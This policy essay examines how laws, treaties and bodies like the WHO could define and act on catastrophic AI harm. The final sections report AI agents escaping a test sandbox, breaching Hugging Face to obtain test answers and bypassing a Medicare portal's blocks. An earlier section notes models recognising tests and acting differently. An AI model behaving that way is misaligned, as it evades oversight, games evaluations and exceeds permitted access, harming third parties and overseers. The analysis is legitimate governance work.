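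Aviation also benefits from well-understood parts and long service records. Even so, the FAA does not think anyone can usefully calculate the probability of a crew error, and its definition of outside events excludes sabotage. It exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the calculation because too many things affect an evacuation, and instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. A law on AI could similarly require a tested way to shut down an agent without first requiring an estimate of how likely the agent is to escape.

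A wrong assumption can also undermine the calculation. Before two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Boeing had rated a malfunction in the flight control software below catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds.

### Would a limit on each person's risk be enough?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aims to keep the average risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for people living near a nuclear plant, below 0.1 per cent of their risk of death from other accidents. If other accidents kill about 1 in 2,000 Americans a year, the goal is a risk below 1 in 2 million a year. In Britain, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the equivalent risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable"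 below 1 in a million.

Limits on individual risk suit a power station, because the people most at risk live nearby, but they would work badly for many AI harms. If the million people in the earlier example all lived in one city, each would face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, which is the British limit. If the victims could be any million of the world's 8.3 billion people, each person's risk would be about 1 in 83 million, far inside the "broadly acceptable" range, even though the expected death toll would be the same.

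So a law on catastrophe would also need to limit the risk of the whole event. The Netherlands long used a guideline like this for sites that handle dangerous substances. It allowed a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that killed ten people, but only a 1 in 10 million chance of one that killed 100. The larger accident had to be 100 times less likely, though 10 times would have kept the expected deaths equal. The NRC also has a goal for society, which is that nuclear power should be no more dangerous than other viable ways of generating electricity. A general-purpose AI model has no obvious alternative to compare it with in this way.

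Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident by tracing it back to possible causes and following each fault forward to its possible results. They can then check their estimates against past accidents. In 1998 the NRC's advisers recommended making the frequency of core damage a fundamental goal, set at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, according to NRC (2000). Worldwide, five reactors at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation, or one for every 4,000 reactor-years. The three at Fukushima melted down after the same tsunami knocked out backup generators, so those meltdowns were hardly independent.

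The NRC's policy is that its safety goals are not limits. The NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk* explains that the agency considers uncertainty when it uses these goals to decide whether plants need new safety requirements. Even with decades of records, it does not base that decision on a calculated probability alone.

### What do thousands of clean tests prove?

Bengio's statement that science "cannot guarantee" against catastrophic harm is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, because it would be true whether a model's chance of causing such harm were one in a billion or one in ten. Engineers cannot guarantee that an aircraft will never crash, either. A developer's reply that its model has passed every test may also be weak evidence that the model is safe.

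Suppose that testers run *n* independent trials, and that the model has the same probability *p* of failing in each. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and after 3 million it is 1 in a million. If people made 100 million similar requests a day, the first bound would allow up to 100,000 failures a day and the second up to 100. Testers would need 3 billion trials without a failure to support aviation's figure of one in a billion.

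A model that never fails and one that fails slightly less often than the upper bound could both produce a clean record, so the bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. A single failure would prove that the rate is above zero and raise the upper bound to about 4.7/n.

All this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. AI tests often meet neither condition. Testers might write 30 scenarios and reword each one 100 times. If the model nearly always responds the same way to all rewordings of a scenario, the 3,000 tests provide little more information than 30 would, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

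A worse problem is that some models recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently then. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now recognise tests more often. Running more tests that these models can recognise would not show how they behave elsewhere, just as taking more photographs with visible speed cameras would not show how fast people drive on other roads.

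Attackers choose their requests deliberately. If one prompt in a billion gets past a model's safeguards, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and share it. Developers also change their models and the tools connected to them, so a clean record for one version may not apply to the next. A law that required a certain number of tests would have to define what counts as a separate test and who chooses the scenarios.

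### Should the law wait for better evidence?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI stresses the danger of waiting for evidence until it is too late to act. Bengio and colleagues also warn that governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work. As an example of companies acting under uncertainty, they cite several developers that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models would do so, but adding unnecessary safeguards would probably have done much less harm than releasing dangerous models without them.

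A precautionary approach can be mild or strict. Under the mild form, which governments adopted in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, uncertainty is no excuse for postponing protective measures. The strict form would prohibit a technology until somebody proved it safe. Since no number of successful tests can prove that a failure rate is zero, a strict law would have to specify how much risk it allowed.

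The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strict precaution gives no guidance, because every option has risks, including doing nothing. A government that kept a model off the market because it might help somebody make a pathogen could also delay a vaccine. Sunstein still supports precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as regulators also consider the downsides of those precautions. His argument supports temporary restrictions on a model better than it supports a permanent ban.

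Researchers at Google DeepMind take a similar position in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks. They accept that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but think waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable when the harm would be severe. They would prepare for some risks now and defer others until more is known about the relevant capabilities. They expect safety research to advance quickly enough to reveal the deferred risks before they cause harm, but cannot be sure it will, and their approach depends on it.

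When the evidence is uncertain, the outcome of a legal dispute may depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose that a law bars models with more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the evidence places a model's risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million. The model would stay on the market if the regulator had to prove that the risk was too high, but would be removed if the developer had to prove that it was low enough.

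Aviation places the burden of proof on the manufacturer. When there is too little data on a new kind of system, the FAA expects extra caution in the design or the analysis, and the manufacturer may later use experience in service to show that some of that caution was unnecessary. This approach would be reasonable for AI when a developer can release a system gradually and withdraw it, but it would not work for a model whose weights the developer had already published.

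A legislature should also keep the standard of proof separate from the probability of harm. Civil courts normally ask whether a fact is more likely than not. Applied to a forecast, this standard would require a court to be more than 50% confident that the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 100,000. The catastrophe itself would not have to be more than 50% likely, though someone could argue that it did if the law were carelessly drafted.

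### Could anyone set a reliable probability for AI?

Koessler and colleagues wanted regulators and companies to try setting risk thresholds, which they define as limits on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. They considered a risk threshold more principled than a capability threshold because it is based directly on how much danger society will accept, and because it makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that a risk is tolerable. But they thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to determine a release decision.

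They proposed working backwards from a risk threshold. A regulator would first set the acceptable risk of a particular harm, such as a cyberattack that caused a certain amount of damage. Analysts would then map the steps from a model's abilities to that harm, and work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back under. Those abilities would become the capability thresholds that testers check. The risk threshold would inform the choice of capability thresholds without dictating it, and could have a larger role if risk estimates improved.

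A simple calculation shows how far the estimates have to improve. Suppose an attacker has to complete four steps and has a 1 in 10 chance at each, which gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If a model raised the chance at two of the steps to 1 in 2, the overall chance would rise to 1 in 400. But if the original figure for each step could be three times too high or too low, the original chance of success could be anywhere from about 1 in 800,000 to 1 in 120, even without considering how many people would try. A company that preferred a low number could easily find one within that range, and Koessler and colleagues warned that a risk threshold would give it a reason to.

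Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers still relied mainly on capability thresholds. There has been some progress. One approach divides an attack into steps, estimates the risk without AI, and then uses test results to estimate how much risk a model adds. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyber risk. The risk of loss of control is much harder to estimate because there is no relevant historical data. Expert judgment could fill some of the gap, but it is not yet clear how far to trust it on frontier AI.

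Ziosi and colleagues also criticise how companies use marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. If each new model is compared only with its predecessor, and each adds 10%, the risk will be about 2.6 times as high after ten releases, although no single release looks alarming. A legal limit would need a fixed baseline, and someone other than the companies would need to set the limit. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation, the FAA decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable.

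### What does it mean for a model to contribute materially?

Marginal risk also matters when a court has to decide what caused a harm. A man might attack a city's water system after planning the attack with one company's chatbot, writing the malicious code with another company's agent, and learning how the pumps work from a manual he found online. The usual legal test is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The chatbot's developer could answer that the man would otherwise have used a rival chatbot, and the rival's developer could have said the same if he had used theirs.

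SB 53 uses a test of material contribution, which can avoid this result. British courts have used such a test since a 1956 case about a steelworker with a lung disease. He had inhaled silica dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one. He could not prove that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from that source, but the House of Lords held the employer liable because that dust had contributed more than negligibly to his illness. If a court took the same approach to AI, the chatbot's developer could still be liable despite the online manual.

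The comparison only goes so far. Dust builds up in the lungs, so every source makes the disease a little worse, but a chatbot's answer may have made no difference to an attack if the man already knew it. A court could ask how much the model raised his chance of success:

share of successes due to the model = (chance with the model − chance without it) ÷ chance with the model

If 2% of attacks of a given kind succeed without the model and 5% succeed with it, the model accounts for 60% of the successes, so it probably made the difference in any one successful attack. If the chance rises only to 3%, the model accounts for 33%, so it probably did not. Yet over 10,000 attempts, that smaller rise would mean 100 more successful attacks. A law meant to prevent harm should therefore treat an increase in risk as enough, even if nobody could prove afterwards that the model had caused any particular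 attack to succeed.

Uplift studies can estimate these percentages by comparing people who attempt a task with and without a model. Casper and Mindermann want researchers to pair such studies on biological and chemical weapons with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. The result depends heavily on which tools the people without the model are allowed to use. A chatbot may add a great deal if they have only a library, but almost nothing if they have three rival chatbots. If every developer could use the others' models as its baseline, each might show that it had contributed nothing to a harm that would not have happened without AI.

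Other software also complicates the comparison. An agent's attack may succeed only because another company gave the agent a search tool, a password and permission to run code. To test how much the model contributed, investigators could replace it with a weaker one, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the attack still worked. If it did, the model probably contributed little. If it failed, the model and the tools may both have contributed materially, since a harm can have more than one legal cause.

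To run that experiment after an attack, investigators would need to know what the man asked and what the model answered. The company that ran the model may have those records, but if he downloaded an open model and ran it on his own computer, there may be none. Watermarks and similar traces can sometimes link an output to a particular model, although Ziosi and colleagues say more research is needed on how regulators could use them to establish responsibility. A legislature could partly address this by requiring companies to keep records for a fixed period. The law could also presume that a model contributed to the attack if its operator cannot produce records it was required to keep.

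## Who would decide, and what would follow?

A government that cannot tell whether a model contributed to an attack can still warn other countries about it. A mistaken warning would waste a few days of some officials' time, but if a court wrongly imprisoned the developer's chief executive on the same evidence, that would be a grave injustice. How exactly a law must define "catastrophic" therefore depends on what follows when somebody decides that a harm or a risk is catastrophic.

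### When does a law need exact wording?

The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules and standards differ mainly in when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anybody acts, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. A rule takes more work to write because somebody has to study the problem first, but a standard takes more work to use, because people need legal advice to predict how a court will read it and every dispute involves arguing over what the words mean.

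The better choice therefore depends on how often people will use the law. Suppose a rule on releasing AI models costs $10 million more to write than a standard, but saves $50,000 each time a company or a court applies it. The rule pays for itself after 200 uses. For a situation that arises once in several decades, a standard would be cheaper, and the court could consider facts that nobody foresaw.

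A rule is better suited to the decisions that a law to prevent AI catastrophes would govern, such as whether to release a model or report an incident, because companies make them all the time. The catastrophes themselves have never happened, which seems to favour a standard, but a standard gets much of its meaning from past cases, and here there are none. A regulator could supply some of that meaning by publishing guidance.

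Criminal law leaves lawmakers less choice. Under Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a court may convict people only of something that was already a crime when they did it. The European Court of Human Rights has held that the law must be clear enough for people to foresee, if necessary with legal advice, which acts are crimes. In 1996 it ruled against a French supermarket manager whose shop had sold products such as vitamin C and antiseptic alcohol, which the French courts treated as medicines that only pharmacists could sell. The legal definition of a medicine was vague, but the Court expected somebody running a business to take special care and ask a lawyer. It would probably expect at least as much of a company that trains frontier models.

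American courts may strike down a criminal law as "void for vagueness" if ordinary people have to guess what it means, or if it leaves police and prosecutors free to choose whom to pursue. The most relevant case for AI is *Johnson v. United States*, from 2015. A federal statute set a minimum sentence of 15 years for felons caught with a gun if they had three earlier convictions for violent or serious drug crimes. Violent crimes included any that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". To apply this clause, judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, estimate how risky it was and decide whether that was risky enough. The Supreme Court had tried to interpret the clause in four earlier cases before it struck the clause down.

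A law that made it a crime to release a model with "a serious potential risk of catastrophic harm" would be open to the same challenge. It might survive, because the Court said it was not casting doubt on laws that apply a term like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. Prosecutors would have a much better case if they could show that managers knew of a particular danger and released the model anyway. Courts also tolerate vaguer wording in civil laws on business, which helps SB 53 because a company that misjudges what is "foreseeable and material" faces a civil penalty rather than prison.

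### Which consequences need the most precision?

The possible consequences of meeting a threshold range from a phone call to a war:

| Consequence | Who would probably decide | Cost of a mistake | How exact the term must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifying other states | The government where the incident began | Embarrassment and wasted effort | Loose |
| Independent audit | A regulator | Fees, staff time and perhaps a leaked secret | Fairly loose |
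| Suspending a model | A regulator, subject to a court | Lost revenue and interrupted services | Clear enough to apply within hours |
| Civil liability | A court, after the harm | Compensation the company did not owe | Loose, unless special rules apply to catastrophes |
| Criminal penalty | Prosecutors and a court | A wrongful conviction | Exact |
| Security Council action | At least nine members, with no veto | Unjustified sanctions or force | Very loose in practice |

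The threshold for suspension is the hardest to set, because a regulator has to act before the evidence is complete. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and the United States did so on 13 March, before investigators had established the cause. Neither country had to predict how many people another crash would kill. Airlines could replace some of the aircraft, but a hospital or power company might have no replacement for an AI model. A regulator that switched off a widely used model without notice could cause the kind of outage that Türk fears.

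Civil liability usually needs no definition of catastrophe. A court awards compensation for the loss that the victims prove, whether the total is $10,000 or $10 billion. A definition matters if the law makes developers liable without fault, or opens a public fund, only for catastrophes. Victims whose losses fall just below the threshold might then get nothing, so both sides would dispute the exact size of the loss.

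The Security Council has the greatest powers, but its test for using them is one of the vaguest. Once it has found a "threat to the peace", it can call for provisional measures under Article 40 of the UN Charter, order states to cut economic relations or communications under Article 41, and authorise force under Article 42. It has read the phrase widely. In 2014 it found that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security, even though the outbreak did not involve an attack. In 2004 it ordered every state, in Resolution 1540, to pass laws against terrorists and other non-state groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Those laws should already cover a terrorist who makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help, and the Council could in theory order states to pass similar laws for the companies that develop frontier models.

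The Council can work with such a vague term because its votes and vetoes limit when it can act, as a definition does elsewhere. But those limits depend on politics. A medium-sized country with a reckless AI company might face sanctions, while the United States and China could veto any measure against their own companies, however large the harm.

### Should diplomats leave the term open?

Diplomats have good reasons not to define catastrophic harm. An open term is easier to agree on and can cover a disaster that nobody thought of when they wrote the text. If the text set a numerical threshold, a hostile government would also know how much damage it could do without consequences.

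Governments can also be reluctant to use a defined term when it carries a legal duty. The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide and obliges its parties to prevent it. During the killings in Rwanda in 1994, American officials avoided calling them genocide for weeks. A Defense Department paper from that May warned that such a finding could commit the government to do something. The officials knew roughly what was happening, but they did not want the duty that came with the word. A government might be just as slow to say that its country's most valuable company had caused a catastrophe.

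The case against an open term is strongest during a crisis. If two governments have promised to tell each other about catastrophic risks, and an AI agent from one country gets into the other's power grid, officials will have to settle what the promise covers while the agent is still running. A government with something to hide can say the incident was not grave enough to report. Powerful states can also apply an open term to their rivals and not to themselves, and companies cannot prepare for a duty if nobody has defined its limits.

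A treaty can avoid much of this trouble by leaving "catastrophic" fairly open but specifying exactly who must report what, how soon, and who decides.

### How does the WHO declare an emergency?

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, work this way. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, administers them. Governments rewrote the Regulations in 2005, after China had been slow to report the SARS epidemic. The Regulations define a "public health emergency of international concern" as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The definition includes no minimum number of deaths, and "extraordinary" is hardly more exact than "catastrophic".

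The procedure is much more exact. It begins in the country where the event happens, where officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report using a flow chart in Annex 2. They must notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza. For other events, including those whose cause is unknown, they answer four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
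- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. Of the 16 possible sets of answers, 11 lead to notification, so the test is stricter than ENMOD's "or" and looser than the "and" of Additional Protocol I. Suppose a dozen people in a port city have an unexplained pneumonia. Officials may not yet know whether it is serious, but it is unusual and could spread abroad by ship, so they must report it, without having to predict a pandemic. The WHO may also act on reports from doctors or newspapers and ask the government to confirm them, so a government cannot prevent scrutiny of an outbreak by staying silent.

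The WHO's Director-General then decides whether the event is an emergency. He consults the government concerned and convenes a committee of outside experts, which advises him but cannot overrule him. If he declares one, he issues temporary recommendations on matters such as screening travellers. These expire after three months unless he renews them, and states do not have to follow them. Governments would probably not have let one official make this decision on a vague test if the consequences were harsher.

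In 2024, governments added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", which came into force in September 2025. The disease must be spreading widely in several states, exceeding the capacity of their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. Because a high risk is enough, the Director-General can act before hospitals are full. The disease must also require rapid international action by whole governments and societies. All of these conditions must apply, so the test is much stricter than the one in Annex 2. Like Tran's description of catastrophic AI harm, it depends partly on whether states can cope, and it doesn't set a minimum number of deaths either.

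### Late and disputed declarations

The WHO declared eight emergencies between 2009 and 2024, and people complained about many of them. Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014, but the WHO didn't declare an emergency until August, after nearly 1,000 deaths. During a later outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the committee advised against a declaration three times, partly because some members feared that other countries would close their borders. The WHO declared an emergency in July 2019, almost a year after the outbreak began and after more than 1,600 deaths.

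Critics have also accused the WHO of overreacting. The 2009 influenza pandemic turned out milder than many experts had feared, and European parliamentarians said the WHO had caused governments to waste money on vaccines. The WHO had kept the names of most committee members secret, which made it harder to answer suspicions that drug companies had influenced them. In 2022, nine members of the committee opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six favoured it. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway.

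The covid pandemic showed that a timely declaration may not be enough. The committee was split on 22 and 23 January 2020 and asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert, because the only options were to declare an emergency or issue no alert. Tedros declared the emergency on 30 January, but many governments did little until he called covid a pandemic on 11 March, even though that word had no legal effect under the Regulations at the time. The new level gives the word a legal definition, but it ranks above an emergency, while the level the committee suggested would have ranked below one.

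Countries also have a reason not to report. When South African scientists announced the omicron variant in November 2021, other governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. If a country's AI company reported an escaped agent, foreign customers might similarly cancel their contracts, while a country that hid an incident might keep its customers.

### What did the Global Dialogue agree?

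Nothing like the WHO exists for AI. Officials could fairly easily adapt the questions in Annex 2 to ask whether an AI incident is serious, unusual and likely to cross borders, but they would have nobody to send the answers to. The Panel can describe evidence but may not prescribe policy, so it could not declare an emergency that comes with recommendations.

Governments could give a new body that job, and the Global Dialogue is the obvious place to discuss it. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary of the July meeting on 8 September. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw convergence in four areas:

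- AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks;
- the divides between countries in computing power, skills and institutions;
- human rights, and especially the protection of children;
- the need for international cooperation, with the UN as a place to convene it.

None of these is a threshold for catastrophic harm or a proposal for who would apply one. Even the agreement on human rights looks thin. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis of the countries' statements by three international lawyers in EJIL: Talk!, found that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay based their positions on human rights, but the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention them. It also found very little in the statements about which forum should stop AI from becoming a danger to peace or security. It judged universal access to AI to be the subject most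 likely to produce commitments.

Joris de Mooij argues in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the Dialogue's main strength is its legitimacy, which comes from every country taking part on formally equal terms. This equal participation also makes it harder for countries to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator.

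### Who wants red lines, and who would check them?

Others have asked for more than the Dialogue produced. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, signed by more than 200 public figures, urged governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026 and to set up an independent body to enforce them. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) noted that no such agreement existed four months before that deadline. It added that the EU's AI Act already bans some practices, including social scoring, but that these bans cover how people use AI. Türk's example of an AI that escapes its testing environment is instead about what a system can do.

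Campaigners have not settled this point either. Civil society groups asked the Dialogue's co-chairs to include a list of prohibitions, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The list combines uses, such as biometric mass surveillance, with a capability, enhancing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. At a meeting in Geneva the day after the Dialogue, participants in a session on red lines called for a shared understanding of what a red line is. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that they wanted to base it on human rights law, and that some uses might become unacceptable only at a large enough scale. A red line would then depend on severity, and someone would again have to decide what level of severity was unacceptable.

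The proposals agree more about verification. Türk wants it to be independent, and the Institute for Human Rights and Business, in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), asked for mandatory audits before release. The institute also wanted countries to align their rules on when to pause or prohibit AI, and asked what leverage governments would have over a company that refused to comply. But it acknowledged that there are no widely accepted, independent methods for checking whether a system is safe.

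Nuclear inspectors do have such methods. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses a "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. If its governing board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the board can report the state to the Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. The Council imposed sanctions that December. The inspectors supplied the facts and the Council decided what followed, but this worked only because inspectors can weigh plutonium.

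Guterres has asked governments to build something similar for AI. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged them to create a multilateral framework for managing AI risks by next year, with independent and credible oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). The next day, he told the Security Council that this meant agreeing on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He also said the Council had a "special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace.

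Common methods would be useful even without a common threshold. If American and Chinese testers used the same method to measure a model's ability to help with a pathogen, their governments could understand each other's results even if they disagreed about the acceptable score. But Guterres did not say what the baselines should be or who would provide the oversight, and his term ends before the deadline he proposed.

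### The US–China channel and the White House accord

The United States and China have come closest to a duty to notify. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at the two countries' first official talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. But in Peru that November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Anthropic's release of its Mythos model to a restricted group revived interest in an emergency channel in 2026, and in September Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set one up.

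The US and China do not seem to have agreed on what would trigger a call. Before the summit, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's statement, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, refers only to "AI incidents". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that in November Bessent spoke of "serious incidents". An agent that stole a private company's customer records would be an AI incident and perhaps a serious one, but probably not a threat to national security.

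Experts also disagree about the right trigger. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger was an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger is better for early warning, because the break-in comes before the damage. It would also help a government show that an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. It would lead to more calls, but each would take little effort. Triolo also said that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, because they cannot share information they do not have.

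The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The agreement needs better confirmation, because another account, 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*, doesn't mention guardrails, only Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

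In the United States, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit. An auditor could find problems that a company had missed, but if the company ignored the findings, the accord would give the government no power to fine it or suspend its model.

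### What do states that reject central authority say?

On the day he met Xi, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He also said that AI had some bad elements that people had to manage carefully. His objection to international control would not rule out a notification channel.

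The Security Council had heard a similar objection on 23 September. The American representative said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause, 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Russia's representative wanted human control over AI, but said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. France, which chaired the meeting, asked for common rules within the UN and a global mechanism for governing AI. A binding resolution looks very unlikely for now because these three permanent members disagree so widely.

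The objectors have some good arguments. A central body might be slow, know less about frontier models than the companies do, or fall under the influence of a rival government. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that China tends to see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap, and many American officials would suspect the same of a Chinese proposal. A body that could suspend a model everywhere would also have enormous power over the companies and countries that depend on that model.

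These arguments are weaker against a body like the WHO, which can only collect reports, declare an emergency and make recommendations. Even so, the United States refused in July 2025 to accept the 2024 amendments to the Health Regulations, and it left the WHO in January 2026. It objected, among other things, that the amendments' terminology was vague and broad, and it raised concerns about sovereignty. Exact wording might have answered the objection about terminology, but probably not the concerns about sovereignty.

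States could instead agree on what to report and leave every decision about penalties and suspensions to national authorities, with no central body above them. The US–China channel could develop in this direction. Its main defect is that it connects only two countries. VOA also mentions that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal in Australia, and a US–China channel would not have required either country to tell Australia anything.

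## How would the definitions sort particular cases?

The agent that broke into the Australian health portal alarmed a government but did too little damage to clearly meet any existing definition of grave harm, while a single death linked to a chatbot can meet one of them. To show such differences, this section applies five definitions to the same events: California's "catastrophic risk", the EU's "serious incident" (with the Code of Practice's additions), OpenAI's "severe harm", ENMOD's "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects", and "significant transboundary harm" in international law. ENMOD is only an analogy because it deals with hostile changes to the natural environment.

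### What happened in the three real cases?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had weakened their usual refusals and given them no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the test answers, and broke into its systems over a weekend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

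According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company rebuilt the affected machines and found no tampering with its public models. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the attackers and called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI later found that the models had also used four accounts on other services. Neither company reported any injuries or gave a figure for the losses.

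In the Australian incident, OpenAI had given an agent a more ordinary task, researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian institute, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent bypassed the block and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, dates this to the early morning of 19 June in eastern Australia. It was still 18 June in the United States, which is probably why some reports give that date.

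OpenAI told the Australian agency that the model had read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the model had seen patient records or deleted anything. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal holds only aggregated data (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026) and called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

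The remaining real case is the group of deaths that the Panel linked to flattering chatbots. Gizmodo mentions a murder-suicide in Connecticut reportedly linked to conversations with ChatGPT. A man killed his mother and himself in August 2025, and her estate later sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had reinforced his paranoid delusions. Nobody has a reliable count of such deaths.

### Three invented cases and the results

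The other three cases are invented. In each, an American company developed the frontier model and the victims live in the EU.

- **Pathogen:** A man with no laboratory training gets expert help from a model, makes a pathogen and releases it in a city. Sixty people die within three weeks, and the outbreak stops.
- **Outage:** A faulty update stops the AI agents that run the water and banking systems of a small state. Its 500,000 people, who live in an area of 1,000 square kilometres, have neither service for ten days, and 20 of them die.
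- **Frauds:** Criminals set AI agents to cheat people out of their savings, then leave the agents to work unsupervised. Over a year the agents commit 100,000 separate frauds, which cost the victims $3 billion, or $30,000 each on average.

In the table, "harm" means the damage done is enough to meet the test. "Risk only" means the damage done is not enough, but the incident is evidence that a model could do enough. The table does not account for limits on where the American and European laws apply.

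| Case | California | EU | OpenAI | ENMOD's words | Transboundary harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (real) | Risk only | Harm, probably | Risk only | No | Risk only, arguably |
| Medicare portal (real) | Weak evidence of risk | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| Chatbot deaths (real) | No | Harm, if the chatbot led to a death | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Pathogen (invented) | Harm | Harm | Risk only | Harm | Disputed |
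| Outage (invented) | No | Harm | No | Harm | Disputed |
| Frauds (invented) | No | Harm, probably | No | Harm | No |

### When does an incident only show a risk?

The Hugging Face agents did two things on California's list when they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The incident lacked the required damage, since nobody is known to have been hurt and nothing either company disclosed suggests a loss of $1 billion. But SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by what could happen, so a developer could not dismiss the incident just because the losses were small. It would have to consider what might have happened if the agents had expected to find the answers in a hospital's network.

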